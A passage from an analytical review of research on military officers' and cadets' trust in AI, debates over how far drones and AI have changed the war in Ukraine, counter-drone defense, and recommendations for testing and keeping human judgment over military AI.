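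The conjoint result for rivals contrasts with the vignette survey, where officers who feared an arms race reported more trust. The conjoint result is better evidence about causes because Lushenko could randomly assign the rival country, but not officers' fear of an arms race. Still, officers' reactions may have cancelled out. Some wrote that they felt less confident when China had the technology, since China might also have developed ways to defeat it, while others may have felt pressure to keep up. Each of the six possible countries also appeared in only about 140 of the slightly more than 800 rated profiles, too few to rule out a small effect.

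### Battlefield equipment or strategic decisions?

The 2026 paper presents these findings as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions, but in its scenario the war has already begun and no one consults AI about whether to widen or end it. Lushenko gave a more natural description of the same survey when he wrote for the Modern War Institute that it was about trust in working with AI "on the battlefield".

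Lushenko defends the strategic reading by arguing that senior officers, who have to turn tactical actions into campaigns that serve strategic aims, probably judge AI by much the same standards at every level. He also cites Miron and colleagues, who found that senior British officers drew on similar factors for tactical, operational and strategic uses of AI.

His own vignette survey counts against this argument, since officers at the same colleges in the same month trusted AI less when it made strategic decisions. The same factors might still matter at each level even if overall trust differs, but some are hard to apply to strategic decisions. For example, a false-positive rate has a clear meaning for a system that identifies targets, but no obvious meaning for advice on whether an adversary will back down, because such a crisis happens once and nobody learns what would have followed from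 the other choice. Until someone runs the experiment with strategic scenarios, its results are best taken as evidence about equipment for a major war.

### Public support in nine countries

A larger study suggests that lethality and autonomy matter well beyond the US officer corps. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch preregistered their hypotheses and surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from satellite image analysis to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

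In every country, people rated the three lethal uses lower than the three non-lethal ones, and the fully autonomous lethal system lowest. But that system's average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. Like the officers, the public in most countries was uneasy about autonomous killing but did not reject it outright. The researchers note that the system in their question was defensive, and an offensive one would probably have met more resistance.

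The study also indicates how much people's general attitudes matter, which Lushenko's conjoint experiment was not built to measure. The best predictor of support for military AI was the belief that AI benefits society. Each additional point on that seven-point scale was associated with 0.45 of a point more support. Hawkishness was the next best predictor, at 0.17. The moral conviction that machines should never make life-and-death decisions had almost no relation to support for the six uses combined, but it did predict opposition to the fully autonomous lethal system.

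People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. Perhaps people who consider AI dangerous also think it dangerous to let other countries have it first. That would resemble the trust paradox, but the study measured whether people thought military use of AI was appropriate, not whether they trusted it. Its correlations also can't show that fear of AI causes support for its military use.

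### Cadets

If experience makes officers cautious, cadets might be less cautious. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. According to his article for the Modern War Institute, the cadets trusted military AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept systems that misidentify more targets, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission.

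Lushenko says the cadets' attitude is not the misplaced optimism that scholars often attribute to the young, but the survey can't rule that out. A cadet who accepts more errors for the sake of the mission may have weighed the harm carefully, or may never have seen the results of misidentifying a target. Comparing cadets with colonels also can't separate the effect of generation from that of inexperience. If inexperience is the cause, the difference should shrink as the cadets rise through the ranks.

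Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War*, questioned the assumption that junior personnel will trust AI. On the podcast, Lushenko concluded that cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare" about as much as they trust AI for strategic decisions. A survey of attitudes only weakly supports this claim about training. Testing it would require comparing trained and untrained cadets.

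Sparrow was warier of taking young people's attitudes as a guide. He said that people who grow up with a technology may understand it better, or they may have stopped noticing what is wrong with it. Henschke added that finding out whether people trust a system is different from finding out whether it deserves their trust.

### What cadets do with AI advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, observed people using AI, which none of these surveys did. In a May 2025 experiment, they gave 236 West Point cadets seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice from what they were told was either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had undergone extensive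 testing or was still being tested. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, the error rate was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

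Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when it had not (4.6 percent), but it hardly mattered to them whether the adviser was human or AI. The young members of the public responded to neither difference. This is good evidence for Lushenko's view that military trust depends on a system's qualities, and it comes from behavior instead of opinions.

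The study casts some doubt on Lushenko's way of measuring trust. Cadets and the public reported similar trust in AI, averaging .61 and .59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the public was more than twice as likely to follow bad advice. People's attitudes to AI also did not significantly predict who in the study made that mistake. The trust questions were about AI in general. Lushenko asks about a specific system, which might predict behavior better, but nobody has shown that it does.

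Cadets and the public seemed equally prone to algorithm aversion, failing to follow correct AI advice in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of trials, respectively. These figures probably exaggerate the problem because Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the person switched answers. Their total of 516 cadet trials is about what one would expect if it covered every easier trial with AI advice, so it seems to include many in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, leaving no reason to switch.

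The cadets' advantage may not come from their training, either. In the practice rounds they identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 percent, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but they could not adjust for everything that distinguishes West Point cadets from other students, or for the three years between the surveys. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), claims more than the experiment showed, since the researchers trained nobody. Kahn and her colleagues note that sergeants, officers from other services and officers later in their careers may be more or less prone to these errors.

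## How far drones and AI change war, and what Lushenko recommends

Soldiers' trust in AI matters more if AI and drones are about to transform war. Lushenko thinks enthusiasts overstate the effects of both. The best arguments against him come from Mark Milley and Eric Schmidt, and from Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defense minister from 2019 to 2020. Lushenko rejects Milley and Schmidt's vision of coffee-sipping soldiers.

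### The case for a revolution in warfare

Milley and Schmidt (2024) predict in *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* that increasingly autonomous weapons and powerful algorithms will dominate future wars. Much of their argument is about cost. A first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its onboard camera, can cost $500, and ten of them can immobilize a $10 million Russian tank. Defense is expensive by comparison. Iran's drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 cost at most $100 million, while the United States and Israel spent more than $2 billion trying to intercept it.

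They also expect AI to shorten the time between planning and fighting, because it can simulate thousands of ways to fight a battle. An army that adapts slowly could then lose to one with similar equipment. Before the Second World War, all advanced countries had access to tanks, aircraft and radios, but the German army led in combining them and overran most of Europe in 18 months.

Zagorodnyuk (2026) sets a stricter test in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*. To count as a revolution, new technology must make established ways of fighting unreliable and force armies to reorganize. Railways and the telegraph don't qualify, because they transformed logistics and command but left battlefield doctrine largely intact.

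He argues that drones do qualify. Precision used to be expensive, so Western armies bought small numbers of very accurate weapons. Ukraine reportedly made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025, most of them small. A network called Delta combines observations from drones, other sensors and soldiers into one shared picture, and Ukrainian units can strike a target within minutes, sometimes seconds, of finding it. Troops who gather for an attack therefore take losses before they reach the enemy's ground forces. Russia has largely given up big formations and now attacks in groups of a handful of soldiers.

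Jets can't restore the old way of fighting either. A force can defeat the enemy's aircraft and still face swarms of drones flying a few tens of meters up, which undermines Western doctrine's assumption that an army whose aircraft control the sky can move freely on the ground.

The revolution Zagorodnyuk describes has had little to do with AI so far. He considers fully autonomous weapons immature and attributes much of the "intelligence" in drone warfare to human pilots and their teams. Someone could accept his case about cheap drones and still doubt Milley and Schmidt's forecast about algorithms.

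### Lushenko's case

In a February 2024 article for The Conversation, Lushenko accused analysts of conflating the levels of war. He thought drones had been most effective at the tactical level, in single battlefield actions. Small drones could pin down infantry, a job armies normally give to artillery. He saw less success at the operational level, where commanders link battles into campaigns. A Turkish-made drone had helped sink the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea fleet, and sea drones had damaged the bridge to Crimea, but he thought such attacks had only briefly disrupted Russia's use of the Black Sea.

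At the strategic level, which concerns the political aims of the war, he called drones "strategically ineffective". Ukraine had not driven Russia out of the Donbas region, and Russia had not broken Ukraine's will to resist. He acknowledged that drones had psychological effects, since both sides used them to terrorize civilians and make propaganda. Leaders also believed drones gave them an advantage and so bought more, a habit he called "the cult of the drone". He advised countries to rely on combined arms maneuver, in which different kinds of troops and weapons act together at a chosen time and place.

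War on the Rocks' *Drones Are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine but in an Evolutionary Fashion* (2024) also rejected the view that drones had fundamentally changed the character of war.

Lushenko also appeals to a distinction that military scholars often draw between the nature of war and its character. On the podcast he recorded with colleagues in 2024, he said the nature of war is fixed, because war is always a political and human clash of wills, while its character changes with technology. This distinction can't settle the dispute, because Milley and Schmidt also call the nature of war "arguably, immutable". The two sides disagree about how much war's character has changed and whether that affects who wins.

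In *A new military-industrial complex*, published in October 2024, Lushenko and Carter argue in part that "tech bros" and other entrepreneurs drive the debate on military AI, stand to profit immensely from it, and have little or no experience of combat operations.

Schmidt discloses in his article with Milley that he has long invested in defense technology companies. That is a good reason to check his claims about drones, but it doesn't make them wrong. If such interests discredited an argument, they would also discredit Lushenko's, since he and Amoroso acknowledge "a vested interest" in the success of their counter-drone task force. The charge of inexperience also doesn't fit Milley, who is a career soldier.

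The other part of the argument, about evidence, carries more weight because events can confirm or refute its claims, whoever makes them. Lushenko and Carter argue that analysts rely on a few debatable examples from Gaza, Libya and Ukraine, exaggerate the effects, and credit AI with gains that come from better organization. They expect AI to make military staffs more efficient, especially in intelligence and maneuver, and to help them develop plans faster. They don't rule out that autonomous weapons will someday change war dramatically.

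### Ukraine in 2026

Drones now cause most of the casualties that Ukraine inflicts. Zagorodnyuk reports that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's personnel and inflict over 80 percent of enemy casualties. Ukraine's Defense Ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones from January to late October (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). Both figures come from the Ukrainian side, which has reasons to publish high numbers, but even half the ministry's count would be very large.

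Robots are also taking over work on the ground. Farrell (2026) reported in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that the drones completed over 30,000 missions in October, including supply runs and evacuations, more than four times January's 7,511.

Drones still have limits. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* that the Ukrainian drone forces' daily count of hits fell from 688 to 437 when Russia attacked under fog on November 13. A drop of more than a third during an attack suggests that drones can fail when the defender most needs them, though one day proves little.

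AI has changed the fighting less than drones have. In June, Hunder (2026) reported in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* that Ukraine uses AI to fly drones at targets, help plan operations and analyze Russian missile attacks, but that pilots still fly most drones. Danylo Tsvok, the defense AI chief, wants a single system that recommends decisions at every level from frontline units to strategic command. He expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years, if the war lasts.

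Lushenko and Carter's forecast has therefore held up fairly well, although AI guidance has spread beyond staff work. Dozens of Ukrainian units already use one model of autonomous drone, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Its maker, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective", the kind of claim Lushenko and Carter had in mind. Their forecast may not hold for long, because President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

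Drones have not decided the war in Ukraine. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Russia suffered its highest monthly losses since the full-scale invasion began in October 2026, yet intensified its operations before talks in Abu Dhabi. That Russia kept fighting despite these losses supports Lushenko's argument that tactical success doesn't automatically produce political success.

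But Lushenko's standard for a strategic effect is too high. Ukraine's first political aim is to survive, and a weapon that helps a smaller army avoid defeat serves that aim even if it never wins back the Donbas. In his own article, he writes that a Ukrainian drone unit blocked a Russian convoy nearly 50 miles long on its way to Kyiv a month into the invasion, and that Russia abandoned the advance. He calls this a tactical effect, but keeping an enemy out of the capital is clearly a strategic one.

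He also treats the stalemate as evidence that drones don't matter strategically, although drones may be one reason for the stalemate. *Is Ukraine the future of war?* (Ferdiko, 2026) describes a front line blurred into a "kill zone" 40 kilometers deep. If neither army can gather troops in that zone, drones are shaping the war by preventing either side from winning it. It is hard to say how much they contribute, because nobody can observe the same war without drones.

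Another of Lushenko's phrases from 2024, "strategically inconsequential", is too strong, because drones have since reached strategic weapons too. In June 2025, Ukraine used 117 drones against airbases deep inside Russia and says it damaged or destroyed 41 planes, including bombers that carry cruise missiles, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). The attack didn't end the war, but losing bombers reduces what Russia can launch at Ukrainian cities.

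His advice to rely on combined arms maneuver has become the weakest of his recommendations, because drones inflict such heavy losses on maneuvering forces. That could change. Fried (2025) argues in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* that rapid progress in counter-drone measures casts doubt on whether aerial drones will dominate in the long term, and Zagorodnyuk accepts that defenders may not keep their present advantage.

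### Defending against drones

Lushenko's later writing focuses more on how to stop drones than on whether they win wars. In May 2026, he and Amoroso cited an Iranian attack that had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on March 1, and the drones that flew over a Virginia air base in December 2023 and forced the Air Force to relocate F-22 fighters. His concern about such incidents is consistent with his view of Ukraine, since a weapon can do serious harm without deciding a war. He remains skeptical of technological cures. In 2024 he wrote that drones were no "magic bullet", and in 2026 he and Amoroso argued that no single counter-drone weapon would be one either.

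Lushenko and Amoroso recommend layers of defense, including jamming, microwaves that destroy a drone's electronics, interceptor drones and physical barriers. Since the government can't afford the best equipment everywhere, they say it should reserve that equipment for the sites that matter most and face the most likely threats. Other sites should harden their buildings, hide them from above and watch the places from which someone might launch a drone. They compare this approach to the way governments made cars safer, by passing traffic laws and putting barriers around vulnerable sites rather than trying to secure every road.

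They also want common command-and-control software and clearer legal authority for the military, federal agencies and police to act together. In a September 2025 exercise, sensors, weapons and operators did not work well together. In March 2026 the Pentagon awarded an $87 million contract for a shared system.

Lushenko and Amoroso reject a proposed congressional commission that would study the drone threat for a year, because they think the government already knows enough to act. Lushenko is more patient about AI, and Dong, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that there is too little research on how it affects weapons, military decisions and the norms of war. These positions are compatible if small drones are better understood than AI, but the September exercise shows that study can still expose faults that people would miss if they acted urgently.

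### Five recommendations for military AI

Lushenko's first recommendation is to test AI systems more. He bases this on his finding that officers trusted systems more when they were precise and much less when they were deadly to civilians. Testing lets a military learn a system's error rate before the system kills anyone, so the advice would be sound even if testing had no effect on trust.

He also wants the military to state its concepts, doctrine and policies for AI, meaning how it intends to fight with these systems and what rules apply. Officers' trust varied with a system's purpose and the decisions it made, so they have reason to want this information. However, his surveys described the systems themselves and didn't test whether reading a doctrine changes anyone's trust.

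Third, officials should explain how US policy fits international law. This recommendation rests on officers' greater trust in regulated systems and on the public's higher legitimacy ratings for some strikes with multilateral approval. But officers hardly cared who did the regulating, so their answers support having rules more than explaining how those rules fit international law. Henschke doubts that legality would be enough. He argued on the podcast that civilians would deeply distrust an invading force if they believed AI made its strategic decisions, even if the force obeyed all the laws of war.

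The fourth recommendation is to keep human judgment over the use of force. Officers preferred systems that share control with a human over fully autonomous ones, and they trusted AI least when it ran the whole war effort. The recommendation is close to existing US policy. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, permits autonomous weapons but requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many new autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in urgent cases.

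A human can be present without exercising much judgment. Milley and Schmidt cite a report that Israeli personnel spent 20 seconds authorizing each attack on targets identified by an AI program called Lavender. Tsvok, whose country keeps a human in the loop for combat decisions, told Hunder that AI systems could eventually outpace humans. A useful rule would therefore have to specify how much time and information the person needs, which the word "appropriate" does not. The Brennan Center warns that adopting AI without meaningful safeguards or independent oversight could leave the military with unsafe systems that cause excessive civilian harm.

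Lushenko's fifth recommendation is that officers at every rank from lieutenant to colonel learn to work through the full planning process by hand before they add AI. He worries about de-skilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practicing once a machine takes over the work.

He bases this on an exercise at the Army War College, which he described on the podcast. Instructors divided a class into three groups. One went through a military planning process without AI, another used AI to check whether it had missed anything, and the third used AI from the start to write a policy. When the groups came back together, their feedback pointed to the importance of what Lushenko calls abduction, by which he means having enough experience and expertise to "call BS" on what AI produces.

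The exercise is a reasonable teaching device but weak evidence. Lushenko reported what participants concluded but not how good their plans were, so it is unclear which group did best. The exercise also didn't test the order of training he recommends. Testing that would require teaching one class to plan by hand first and another to plan with AI from the start, then giving both an AI-written plan with deliberate errors and counting how many errors each class found.

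Sparrow offered better support for the recommendation on the same podcast. He said research has found that industries differ widely in how well they handle automation, and that airlines have handled it well. Successful industries train people to consider that their instruments may be wrong and to keep up the skills they need to check them. Telling soldiers to verify a target before firing is useless if they have never learned to do it without the machine.

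### Trust in systems that don't deserve it

Lushenko's surveys identify the features that make officers more trusting, but Henschke distinguishes what people trust from what deserves their trust. If the Pentagon used these findings to win officers over, it could raise trust in a poor system as easily as in a good one, for example by publishing a reassuring doctrine for a drone that often misidentifies its targets. Henschke also notes that some philosophers define trust as an unquestioning attitude. That kind of trust is dangerous in important military decisions, and he wants armed forces to encourage questions about AI.

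Testing answers much of this objection if the military rejects systems that fail and tells users where the others are weak. Merely labeling a system "tested" is not enough. In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets gave more weight to advisers described as extensively tested, even though the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

Education helps in a different way, because officers who can plan for themselves are better at noticing a bad plan. This works best when they have time to check and can find out if they were wrong. A pilot with seconds to judge a target doesn't have time to check, and a general weighing strategic advice seldom finds out.

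Henschke's objection applies more strongly to the calls for clearer doctrine and for explaining the law, since both could make officers more trusting without making any weapon more reliable. The military would reduce this risk by publishing the doctrine and legal explanations together with test results, including the failures.
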